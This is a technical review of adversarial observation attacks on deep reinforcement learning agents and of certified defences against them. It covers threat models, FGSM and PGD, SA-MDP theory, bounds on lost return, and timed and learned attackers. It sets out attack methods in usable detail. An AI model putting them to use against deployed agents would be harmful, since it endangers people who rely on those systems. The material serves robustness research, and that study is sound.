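# Certified defences against observation attacks in deep reinforcement learning, and the attacks that followed them

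## Observation attacks, and two ways to measure robustness

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The trained system, called the agent, may play a video game, balance a simulated robot or steer a car. It acts on its observations, and a small, well-chosen change to them can make it fail at a task it otherwise does well. Researchers have published attacks of this kind since 2017, and have also published defences. Some defences were tested against known attacks, while others come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers every attack up to a stated size. Stronger attacks later defeated many of the tested defences, and agents remain vulnerable. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a small change in the input,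 whether from a noisy sensor or a deliberate adversary, can still make a good agent perform much worse.

### The parts of the problem, in a game of Pong

The Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, can illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, which in Pong means the positions and speeds of the ball and both paddles. The *observation* is what the agent receives, here the picture on the screen. At each step the agent picks an *action* (paddle up, paddle down or stay) and receives a *reward*, which is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which here is one game. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and +21. Many papers instead use a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ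 a little below 1.

The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return. After training, the weights stay fixed. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. If the ball is dropping towards the lower corner, the Q-value of "down" might be 0.9 and that of "up" −0.8 (invented numbers). A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates a Q-value for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. An attacker who wants this agent to miss only needs to make the estimate for "up" higher than the estimate for "down" for a few frames.

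Unlike an image classifier's mistake on one picture, an agent's wrong move changes the state it faces at the next step, so the harm from altering one observation depends on when it happens and what follows. In a game such as Pong, a paddle that moves the wrong way early in a rally has time to come back, but the same error just before the ball arrives loses the point.

### What the attacker may change

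An observation attack changes what the agent sees without changing the true state of the environment. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) write s for the true state and ν(s) for what the adversary shows the agent. The agent chooses its action from ν(s), and the environment then moves on from s. Their example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. They formalised this set-up as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which became the field's standard model. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as targets of attack. This report covers only attacks on observations, so it leaves out attacks that poison the training data,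 alter the agent's actions or work through an opponent's moves.

No defence could help against an attacker without limits, who could replace the screen with a picture of another game. A claim of robustness therefore needs a *threat model*, which is a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes threat models this way and argues that nobody can test a claim of robustness without one. In this literature, the attacker usually tries to make the agent's return as low as possible, and may usually show the agent any observation within a distance ε, the budget, of the true one. The set of all such observations is the *perturbation ball*.

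The shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their Atari agents the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, so one observation is a list of 28,224 numbers. Under the *l-infinity norm* with budget ε, the attacker may change all of these numbers, but none by more than ε. The *l2 norm* is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it allows the attacker to concentrate the change on a few pixels. Changing all 28,224 numbers by 0.001 gives an l2 distance of 0.168. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.168 could instead change a single pixel by about a sixth of the way from black to white, which an l-infinity budget of 0.001 forbids.

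A value of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the observation. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, sets ε to 0.05 for one simulated walking robot and 0.15 for another, both on normalised sensor readings, and to 8/255 (about 0.03) for the pixels of a racing game. Although the second robot's ε is three times the first's, its attacker is not necessarily three times as dangerous.

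Zhang and colleagues and Andam and colleagues both set the limit per step, so the attacker gets the same allowance at every observation and cannot save any of it for later. A budget for the whole episode instead caps the total change or the number of steps the attacker may alter. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work by Lin and colleagues on an adversary who may attack at only some time steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a total budget of 1, the attacker could change every observation by 0.001, or change only the ten frames before the ball reaches the paddle, by 0.1 each. A guarantee for changes of 0.001 at every step gives no protection against the second attack.

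Attackers also differ in what they know about the target. A *white-box* attacker knows the network and its weights. A *black-box* attacker does not, but may know the game, the training algorithm or the network's outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, an old principle of cryptography. They point out that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. Huang and colleagues showed that black-box attacks can still work. Their black-box attackers trained their own agent on the same game, computed perturbations against it and used them on the target. The attacks did less damage when the attackers knew less about the target, but in most games the return still fell significantly when the two agents were trained with different algorithms.

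### Attacks that follow the gradient

Random noise is a poor way to find failures inside the ball. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attacker who knows the weights can search for failures far more effectively.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why small input changes can have a large effect, using a network that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Random changes of size ε raise the sum at some inputs and lower it at others, so they mostly cancel. But if each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the sum, which grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For an Atari observation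 with ε = 0.001, the sum grows by about 28 times the average weight size. They argued that real networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

The result was the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). Applied to an agent, it goes as follows. The attacker runs the true observation x through the network and notes the action that gets the most weight. He defines a loss J that is small while the network favours this action and grows as the weight moves elsewhere. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, that is, how J responds to each pixel. The attacker keeps only the signs and takes one step of full size:

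x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for its output. Attacking a DQN takes an extra step, because the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, and the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into smooth probabilities to compute the attack, without changing the agent itself.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in the ball, take a small step of size α along the signs of the gradient, pull any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge, recompute the gradient at the new point and go on:

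xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the pulling back. The attacker can run this from many starting points and keep the worst result. FGSM trusts one gradient for the whole distance, whereas PGD corrects its course as the network bends. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a defence. PGD has become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

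In this form, both methods share a weakness against agents. The loss J measures how far the network moves from its usual action at the current step and does not include the return. An attack can therefore succeed completely by this measure but do little harm if the action it changes hardly affects the return. Researchers later addressed this with learned attackers, trained by reinforcement learning to lower the return itself.

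Huang and colleagues describe their study as the first to use adversarial examples against a reinforcement learning agent at test time. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) using DQN, TRPO and A3C, the last two of which learn a policy directly. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starts, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes with FGSM applied to the observations. Even this crude attack cut the return by half or more in many cases with an l-infinity budget of 0.001. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so saving the attacked frame as such an image erases the change. The result is therefore more striking as evidence of how sensitive the networks are, but less worrying as a practical threat, because an attacker would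 have to alter the numbers after the image has been converted to network input.

### An upper limit and a lower limit

A defender would like to know the *worst-case return*, which is the average return against the best possible attacker within the ball. Carlini and colleagues note that such worst-case quantities can often be computed in theory, for instance by trying every allowed perturbation, but that this is usually intractable in practice. For an agent, the difficulty grows with the length of the episode because the best attacker plans ahead. Researchers therefore try to bound the worst-case return from above and below.

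Every actual attack within the ball is one that the best possible attacker could also have chosen. The worst-case return therefore cannot be higher than the return under that attack, and a successful attack gives an *upper limit*. A certificate of the return covers all the attacks in the ball at once and proves that none of them can push the return below some value. It gives a *lower limit*:

certified lower bound ≤ worst-case return ≤ return under any attack tried

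Suppose an agent has a clean return of 100, the best known attack lowers it to 60, and a certificate guarantees at least 20 (all invented numbers). The strongest possible attack would leave a return somewhere between 20 and 60, but nobody knows where. The gap may exist because the search for attacks was weak, or because the proof method was loose and the agent is much safer than the certificate suggests. Usually one cannot tell which. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) makes the same point about image classifiers, where the bounds on either side can be arbitrarily far from the true value.

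Later work can only narrow the gap. An attack that reduces the average return to 35 would lower the upper limit to 35 without changing the certificate. A tighter proof that guarantees 30 would raise the lower limit to 30. If an attack inside the ball brought the average return down to 10, there would have to be a mistake in the proof, the program or the measurement.

Suppose a second agent has a clean return of 95, a return of 80 under the best attack found, and no certificate. Like the first agent's 60, the 80 is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, and the only guaranteed lower limit is the lowest return the game allows. The next attack may reduce this agent's return to 10, which the first agent's certificate rules out. The second agent would still rank higher in a paper that reports only attacks, although 80 and 60 show only how the two agents have fared against the attacks tried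 so far.

A failed attack never proves that a defence is safe, though it can be weak evidence if the attackers knew the defence and tried hard. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail because someone made a correctable error in applying them. Some defences also cause *gradient masking*, in which harmful observations still exist but the gradient no longer helps an attacker find them. FGSM and PGD then fail, while an attack that doesn't use gradients may succeed. Mądry and colleagues had good reason to think PGD was strong, because they restarted it 100,000 times on single images and found nearly the same loss each time, though they allowed that isolated worse points might exist. Two years later, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reported upper limits on the accuracy of image classifiers under attack.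 For one adversarially trained digit classifier, the new attack gave a limit more than 22% below the one from PGD.

The same thing happens with agents. Andam and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with a clean return of 4,434 against three families of attack, each of which must be trained against the particular agent. The first family reduced its return to 3,108, another to 2,667 and the last to 1,603. If they had tried only the first, the robot would have seemed to keep 70% of its return. They rightly report the lowest figure, but even after 2,328 attackers it is only an upper limit on the return under the strongest possible attack. It is also an estimate, because it is an average over a finite number of episodes (Andam and colleagues used 1,000 per attacker, and Huang and colleagues used ten).

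The same logic applies in papers that measure loss instead of return, but the bounds are reversed because a high loss is bad. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and the certificate gives an upper bound.

A certificate can be correct but useless. For example, a proof that a Pong agent never scores below −21 holds for every agent, because −21 is the lowest possible score. A useful certificate has to come close to what the agent actually achieves, for an ε large enough to matter, and this is hard. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best classifier defences without proofs often had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than anything one could certify. Those estimates came from attacks, so they were upper limits on the true robustness.

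## What can be proved about attacker and defender in general

Some statements about observation attacks hold for every agent in every environment, so one can prove them without examining any particular network. Zhang and colleagues proved several when they introduced the SA-MDP. They showed that the attacker's problem has a neat solution, but that the defender's problem may have no solution of the usual kind. They also linked the loss of return to how far an attacker can shift the agent's choice of actions.

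### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the probability p(s′|s, a) of arriving there, and a discount factor γ. The SA-MDP adds a sixth part, B, which gives for each state s the set B(s) of states that the adversary may show in its place. In practice B(s) is usually the perturbation ball, but the theorems hold for any set.

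The adversary must choose the observation ν(s) from B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)). In the original theorems, both sides are memoryless. The agent uses only the current observation and the adversary only the current state, and neither changes its rule over time.

Two older models resemble observation attacks but don't describe them accurately. In a partially observable decision process, the sensor errs with fixed probabilities, whereas an adversary picks the error that most hurts the particular agent. In a robust decision process, the adversary alters the transition probabilities, which can represent a robot's uncertain weight, but the agent still sees its true state.

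### Finding the best attack

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. The attacker sees the state s and chooses which observation to show, the agent responds with fixed probabilities, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the observations the attacker may show, so the standard results apply. An optimal attack exists, it needs no randomness, and the same attack is the worst one for the agent from every starting state. Memory would not help the attacker either, as long as the agent has none and the budget applies per step.

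The agent's worst-case value V(s), its expected return from s under the best attack, satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

For each allowed observation ŝ, the attacker averages over the agent's possible actions and their consequences, and picks the ŝ with the lowest average. V appears on both sides of the equation, so one starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, substitutes the results for V, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, 459 passes reduce the error to at most 1% of its initial size.

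*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended this to attackers who may also alter states, actions and rewards. The best attack can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the policy can learn the attack by interacting with them. McMahan and colleagues credit Russo and Proutiere, as well as Zhang and colleagues, with earlier formulations of the attack as a decision process.

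For a deep network, this gives a method rather than a solution, because nobody can compute that minimum for every possible screen of an Atari game. Learned attackers approximate the best attack and may miss it.

### A defender with three states

The defender has to choose a policy first, knowing that the attacker will then pick the best attack against it. Zhang and colleagues show what goes wrong with a toy environment of three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. In state 1 the agent earns 1 for moving on and nothing for staying. In states 2 and 3 it earns 1 for staying and nothing for moving on. The adversary may show any state in place of any other, and γ is 0.99. (The transition list printed in their appendix does not match the returns they report, but these rules do.)

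Without an adversary, the best policy is to move on in state 1 and stay in the other two, which earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Under attack, the same policy earns nothing. When the agent is in state 1, the adversary shows it state 2, so the agent stays. When the agent is in state 2 or 3, the adversary shows it state 1, so the agent moves on.

An agent that ignores its observation and tosses a coin is immune to the attack. In each state, one of the two actions gives a reward of 1, so the agent averages 0.5 per step and 50 in total. No deterministic policy does as well from all three starting states. Six of the eight deterministic policies take different actions for different observations, and the attacker can reduce the reward of each to zero. The other two, "always stay" and "always move on", each do worse than the coin from at least one state. In an ordinary decision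 process, randomness is never necessary, because some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one. Randomness helps here because the attacker, who chooses what the agent sees, cannot control the coin toss.

The agent can also stay with a probability other than 0.5. The table gives its worst-case return for five probabilities of staying, each applied whatever the agent sees. The rows for 0, 0.5 and 1 come from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two follow from the same equation.

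| Probability of staying | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Return from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Staying with probability 0.9 beats the fair coin from every state. Raising the probability further increases what the agent earns from states 2 and 3 but reduces what it earns from state 1. A memoryless agent cannot avoid this trade-off by reacting to what it sees, because the adversary could always show it the same state. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must always stay, but then it earns nothing from state 1, where tossing the fair coin would earn 50. So no memoryless policy is best in every state. Researchers later showed that some SA-MDPs do have a best robust policy, namely those in which no allowed perturbation changes which action is right.

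### What memory adds

Zhang and colleagues left open whether an agent that remembers its past observations could do better. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, returned to the three-state example and proved that even with memory no policy is best in every state. The argument above still applies because an agent that is sure of 100 from state 2 must stay after every sequence of observations, and the adversary can produce the same sequences from state 1.

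But memory can help a great deal if the agent knows where it starts. From state 1, it can move on once and then stay for ever, whatever the adversary shows, and earn 100, while the best memoryless policy earns about 61. The same plan fails badly from state 3, because the one move takes the agent to state 1, where it stays and earns nothing. Each of the three starting states needs a different plan.

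Memory also lets an agent recognise some false observations. In one example from Kaplowitz and colleagues, the adversary can swap states 1 and 2 but cannot disguise state 3, which always leads to state 1. An agent that remembers just seeing state 3 therefore knows it is in state 1, whatever it is shown. When they add a fourth state that makes the step after state 3 less certain, Kaplowitz and colleagues expect an adversary facing an agent with memory to adapt by concentrating more of its false reports there.

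If the probability of starting in each state is known, and there are finitely many states and actions, a best robust policy with memory provably exists. The lack of a policy that is best from every starting state is therefore less serious in practice than it sounds, since a benchmark game draws its starting state from a fixed distribution.

Computing that policy is the greater difficulty. McMahan and colleagues prove that the defender's problem is NP-hard to solve, even approximately, when the attacker may alter observations. No known polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result concerns the worst cases in a class somewhat wider than the SA-MDP, in which the environment may itself hide part of the state, so particular cases can be easy. If the attacker may alter everything except observations, the best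 memoryless defence can be computed in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the defender not knowing which state it is in.

Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first algorithm that approximates the best pair of strategies with memory. They split each step into two, one in which only the adversary makes a real choice and one in which only the agent does, which produces a type of game for which a solver already existed. They ran the algorithm on small games that they could check by hand and on the Atari game Freeway, where they looked 12 steps ahead, far short of a full game.

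### How far the return can fall

Since the best defence is usually out of reach, a more modest question is how much return a given agent can lose. Zhang and colleagues answer in terms of the *total variation distance* between two action distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a Pong agent would play up, down and stay with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an altered frame changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

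They bound the gap between clean and worst-case return by a constant times the largest distance D that an attacker can cause in any state:

clean return − worst-case return ≤ 2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · max|R| · D

The proof uses the fact that an agent under attack behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with the policy π(·|ν(s)). Achiam and colleagues had already bounded the difference in return between any two policies in 2017. The first part of their bound covers the rewards lost because the agent picks other actions in the states it would have visited anyway, and the second covers the loss from ending up in other states.

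Andam and colleagues found a slip in the first part. The loss there is at most 2 · max|R| · D per step, and adding it up over all future steps multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ), a factor that Zhang and colleagues had left out. With the factor restored, the two parts add up to

2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)²

Andam and colleagues call the original constant "incorrect" in their main text and describe the mistake as "a minor error" in their appendix. For rewards of magnitude at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the correction raises the constant by 1%, from 19,802 to 20,000.

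A small invented example shows that the correction is still necessary. An agent on a ledge earns 1 for each step it walks. If it ever jumps, it earns −1 at that step and at every later one. Unattacked, it always walks, but an attacker can make it jump with probability δ at each step. The attack lowers its expected return by exactly 2δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)), which is about 0.079 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The originally published bound of 0.06 is therefore false here, while the corrected bound of 0.08 holds.

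Andam and colleagues' second, more important change was to replace the largest distance over all states with the average over the states that the unattacked agent visits, giving earlier steps more weight. A DQN always takes the action it rates highest, so the distance in any state is 1 if the attacker can change that action and 0 otherwise. Under the original bound, one vulnerable state gives D = 1, even if the agent never visits it. In the new version, D is the weighted share of visited states in which the attacker can change the action.

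### Putting numbers in

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound on this loss is 20,000 times the average distance, so it is informative only when that distance is below 0.01. In general, the average distance must be below 1 − γ, which makes the requirement stricter for agents that plan further ahead.

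Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points requires an average distance of no more than 0.0005. For a DQN, that means the attacker can change the action in at most one visited state in 2,000. Many robot controllers draw each action from a bell curve. In one dimension, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to moving the curve's centre by about 2.5% of its standard deviation. If the controller is deterministic, any change of action, however slight, counts as a distance of 1. Andam and colleagues train controllers with random actions but report the clean returns of the deterministic versions, for which the bound is rarely useful.

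A better proof could not give a smaller constant without further assumptions. In the ledge example, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the true gap is 1.98 and the bound is 2. If a jump lost the agent only the reward of that one step, the gap would shrink to about 0.02, but the bound would stay at 2 because it depends only on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the distance. The bound must also hold in environments where one wrong action loses all later reward, so it is about a hundred times too high for the modified example.

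### The bounds with RADIAL and WocaR-RL

Andam and colleagues also derived bounds that contain the objectives of two training methods, RADIAL (2021) and WocaR-RL (2022). RADIAL trains an agent to do well when its action probabilities are as unfavourable as an attacker could make them. WocaR-RL trains the agent to favour actions whose value stays high under attack. Both bounds use the *advantage* of an action, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the policy's actions in that state. An action with an advantage of −5 lowers the agent's expected return by 5 points.

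The theorem of Achiam and colleagues allows any function f of the state, and works with R + γf(s′) − f(s) in place of the plain reward. Setting f to zero gives the corrected bound above. For RADIAL, Andam and colleagues set f to the agent's clean value in each state and obtain

gap ≤ −(1/(1 − γ)) · (average advantage of the actions taken under attack) + (2γ · max|advantage| / (1 − γ)²) · (average distance)

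The first term is the RADIAL objective, apart from a constant factor. It distinguishes harmful changes of action from harmless ones. For example, a wrong paddle movement while the ball is far away has an advantage near zero, so it adds almost nothing. But the averages are over states that the unattacked agent visits, so the second term has to allow for the attack leading the agent to other states. With the same rewards and γ, an advantage can reach 200 in size, as it does for a jump off the ledge, and the constant in the second term is then 3.96 million. This bound is usually a weaker guarantee than the simpler one.

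For WocaR-RL they set f to minus the worst-case value. The resulting bound is

gap ≤ −(1/(1 − γ)) · (average worst-case advantage of the agent's normal actions) + (4 · max|R| / (1 − γ)²) · (average distance)

Here the worst-case advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent would do under attack, assuming the attack continues afterwards. By a standard identity, which Andam and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs, the first term equals the negative of the gap. Moving it to the left and halving both sides recovers the corrected bound of Zhang and colleagues. The inequality therefore shows where the WocaR-RL objective fits in, but it adds no new guarantee about the return.

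Andam and colleagues argue that the distance term, which appears in all three bounds, explains why adding a penalty on that distance makes the other two methods more robust. This is a sensible motivation for the penalty, which did help in their experiments, but it isn't a proof, because lowering an upper bound need not lower the quantity it bounds. Training might lower the bound from 2,000 to 500 while the true gap, which can never exceed 200, grows.

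These bounds are therefore mainly useful for designing the penalty. During training, one estimates how far an attacker could move the action distribution in the states visited, and adds a weighted version of that estimate to the loss. Earlier methods generally leave out the theoretical constant, since a weight of 20,000 could make the penalty outweigh the reward. Andam and colleagues do use the constants, but they take the largest reward or advantage from recorded episodes, rescale the penalty's effect on the policy and drop the terms for changes between updates. They prove a bound on how far the worst-case return could miss its target because of the dropped terms. The trained agent may well be more robust, but it has no useful certified lower bound on its return.

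## Attack experiments inside the perturbation ball

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly lowered the returns of trained agents without enlarging the perturbation ball, first by giving the attacker better targets and later by letting it plan ahead. They started from the attack of Huang and colleagues, which uses FGSM at every step to make the agent's preferred action less likely. This attack does not control which action the agent takes instead, and it is just as strong at steps where the choice of action doesn't affect the return.

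### Choosing when to attack

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for the moments when an attack would lower the agent's reward. In their Pong example, a small change to the observation at step 84 makes the agent lose the point, but one at step 25, when the ball is far away, has no effect on the reward.

An episode of L steps offers 2^L choices of when to attack, far too many to try. Lin and colleagues therefore used a shortcut based on the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

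c(s) = max over a of π(a|s) − min over a of π(a|s)

The attacker acts only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. If a Pong agent gives its three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, c is 0.87. If the probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, c is 0.05, and an attacker with β = 0.5 would wait. For a DQN, the attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities, and the result depends heavily on a scaling constant called the temperature. Two actions with Q-values of 0.9 and 0.8 give c = 0.05 at temperature 1 but almost 1 at temperature 0.01.

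At the steps it chooses to attack, the attacker looks for a small change to the observation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues tested the method on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. It reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking at every step did, with about a quarter as many attacks.

The rule assumes that an agent strongly prefers one action only when the choice matters a lot. This is plausible, but an agent may also have a strong preference when a mistake would barely reduce its return. Kos and Song used a different rule in the same year. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017), they attacked only when the agent's own estimate of its future return was high, since it then had the most to lose. A 2021 follow-up, *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement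 Learning Agents*, criticised the earlier timing rules as heuristics with no theoretical basis and proposed another rule for continuous control.

Choosing which steps to attack makes an attack harder to detect, and it matters when the budget covers the whole episode. But if the budget applies to each step separately, the attacker may alter every observation, so timing alone cannot reduce the agent's return below what the best attack at every step achieves.

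Lin and colleagues also built the enchanting attack, which plans a series of actions that would lead the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. A network trained on video of the game predicts the frame that would follow a given series of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 such series, keeps the 400 whose predicted last frame is closest to the target, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats. It then alters the current observation to make the agent take the first action of the best series. After the agent has moved, the attacker plans again from the new state, in case the last attack failed. The agents reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time. But the attacker needs a good video model and has to know in advance which state to lure the agent into.

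### Pushing towards the worst action

Lowering the probability of the best action may do little harm if the second-best is nearly as good. Suppose the ball in Pong is dropping and the Q-values are 0.9 for "down", 0.85 for "stay" and −0.8 for "up" (invented numbers). An attacker who only makes "down" less likely may cause the agent to choose "stay", which has a Q-value just 0.05 lower. Pattanaik and colleagues instead maximised the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value, here "up".

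Pattanaik and colleagues proposed two attacks. In the simpler one, the attacker adds random noise to the observation several times and looks up the Q-value, in the true state, of the action the agent would take each time. It then shows the agent the version that led to the lowest value. This needs no gradient, and the attacker can check on each attempt whether it has found a harmful action. The other attack follows the gradient of a loss that falls as the worst action becomes more likely. Pattanaik and colleagues also tested their attacks on simple control tasks and simulated robots, where an observation has only a few numbers. Earlier attacks had all used images, so the agents' weakness might have been due to the thousands of pixels the attacker could change.

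The loss they call optimal is optimal only for maximising the probability of one action in one state. The attack also depends on the agent's Q-values being accurate.

Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in the gradient method in 2020. The attacker should look for a false observation ŝ that minimises

Q(s, π(ŝ))

which is the value, in the true state s, of the action the agent takes when it sees ŝ. The original version followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which is the value of that action if the false observation were true. Suppose the attacker shows a walking robot that it is about to fall. The value of that false state is low whatever the robot does, but the robot's reaction may be harmless in the state it is really in. The corrected attack was more successful.

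### Maximal Action Difference and Robust Sarsa

Even the corrected attack needs a Q-function, and many agents don't have one. PPO, a common algorithm for training robot controllers, learns only a value V(s) for each state, and minimising V(ŝ) repeats the mistake just described. If an agent does learn Q-values, they may be inaccurate or have gradients that don't help an attacker, so an attack can fail even if the policy is fragile. Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that do not use the agent's own value estimates.

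The *Maximal Action Difference* (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the agent's action distribution most. For a controller that draws its actions from a bell curve with mean μ and a fixed spread Σ, the attacker maximises

(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The MAD attack maximises the difference between the policy's action distributions for the true and perturbed observations. With a single motor, this difference is the squared shift of the mean action, measured in standard deviations. Ordinary gradient ascent cannot start from the true observation, because the difference has its minimum there and the gradient is zero, so the attacker adds random noise to each gradient step. MAD follows from the theorem that bounds the loss of return by the distance between action distributions. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the largest change of action need not be the most harmful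 one.

*Robust Sarsa* (RS) brings values back, but the attacker trains its own Q-function. The agent's policy is fixed at test time, so the attacker can watch it act and learn how much return follows each action. Sarsa, an older learning algorithm, takes its name from the data it uses at each step: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The attacker minimises

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

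The first sum makes the Q-values consistent with the observed rewards. The second penalises large changes in Q for small changes in the action, because the attacker's Q-function is itself a neural network, and a slight change of input can make its output wrong. For example, its value might drop steeply when a motor command differs slightly from the usual one, even though the robot would keep walking as before. An attacker that followed that gradient would waste its budget on a harmless action.

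One walking robot in their experiments shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Its return was 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under an attack guided by the agent's value estimates, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust Sarsa.

### Why attacking one step at a time falls short

All these attacks except the enchanting attack choose each false observation for its effect on the current action. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved that such an attack can miss the worst case even if the attacker solves its optimisation problem perfectly. They constructed small environments as counterexamples for attacks that target the best action, promote the worst action, minimise the Q-value, or maximise the change in policy.

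In an invented example in the spirit of their proofs, a robot can take a bridge or a road. Undisturbed, it earns 10 by the bridge and 8 by the road. If it is attacked on the way, it falls off the bridge and earns nothing, but still earns 6 on the road. Q-values assume that the robot will act normally after its choice, so the road has the lower Q-value. An attacker who minimises the Q-value therefore sends the robot down the road, where it earns 6. The best attacker leaves it alone at the fork and attacks it on the bridge, so that it earns nothing.

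Robust Sarsa has the same problem, since its Q-function estimates the return of an agent that is not under attack. A more accurate estimate of that return would not help, because the attacker needs to account for how its own later attacks could affect the agent.

### Learned attackers

For a fixed, memoryless agent, finding the best attack means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, so an attacker can search for it with reinforcement learning. Russo and Proutiere proposed such learned attackers in 2019. According to Sun and colleagues, Russo and Proutiere handled images by first reducing them to a small set of features, which takes expert knowledge of the task.

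Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, developed the version of this attack that later papers call SA-RL. The attacker is a second neural network. At each step it receives the true state and outputs a change for every number in the observation. The program adds the changes, clips the result to the perturbation ball and passes it to the agent. The agent acts, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward. A standard algorithm, PPO in their experiments, then adjusts the attacker's weights to increase the attacker's return.

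The attacker can therefore learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. It doesn't need the agent's weights or gradients, but it must run the agent for a very large number of steps and see its rewards. Strong earlier attacks made some simulated robots stop and earn almost nothing, whereas the learned attacker made them walk backwards and earn negative rewards.

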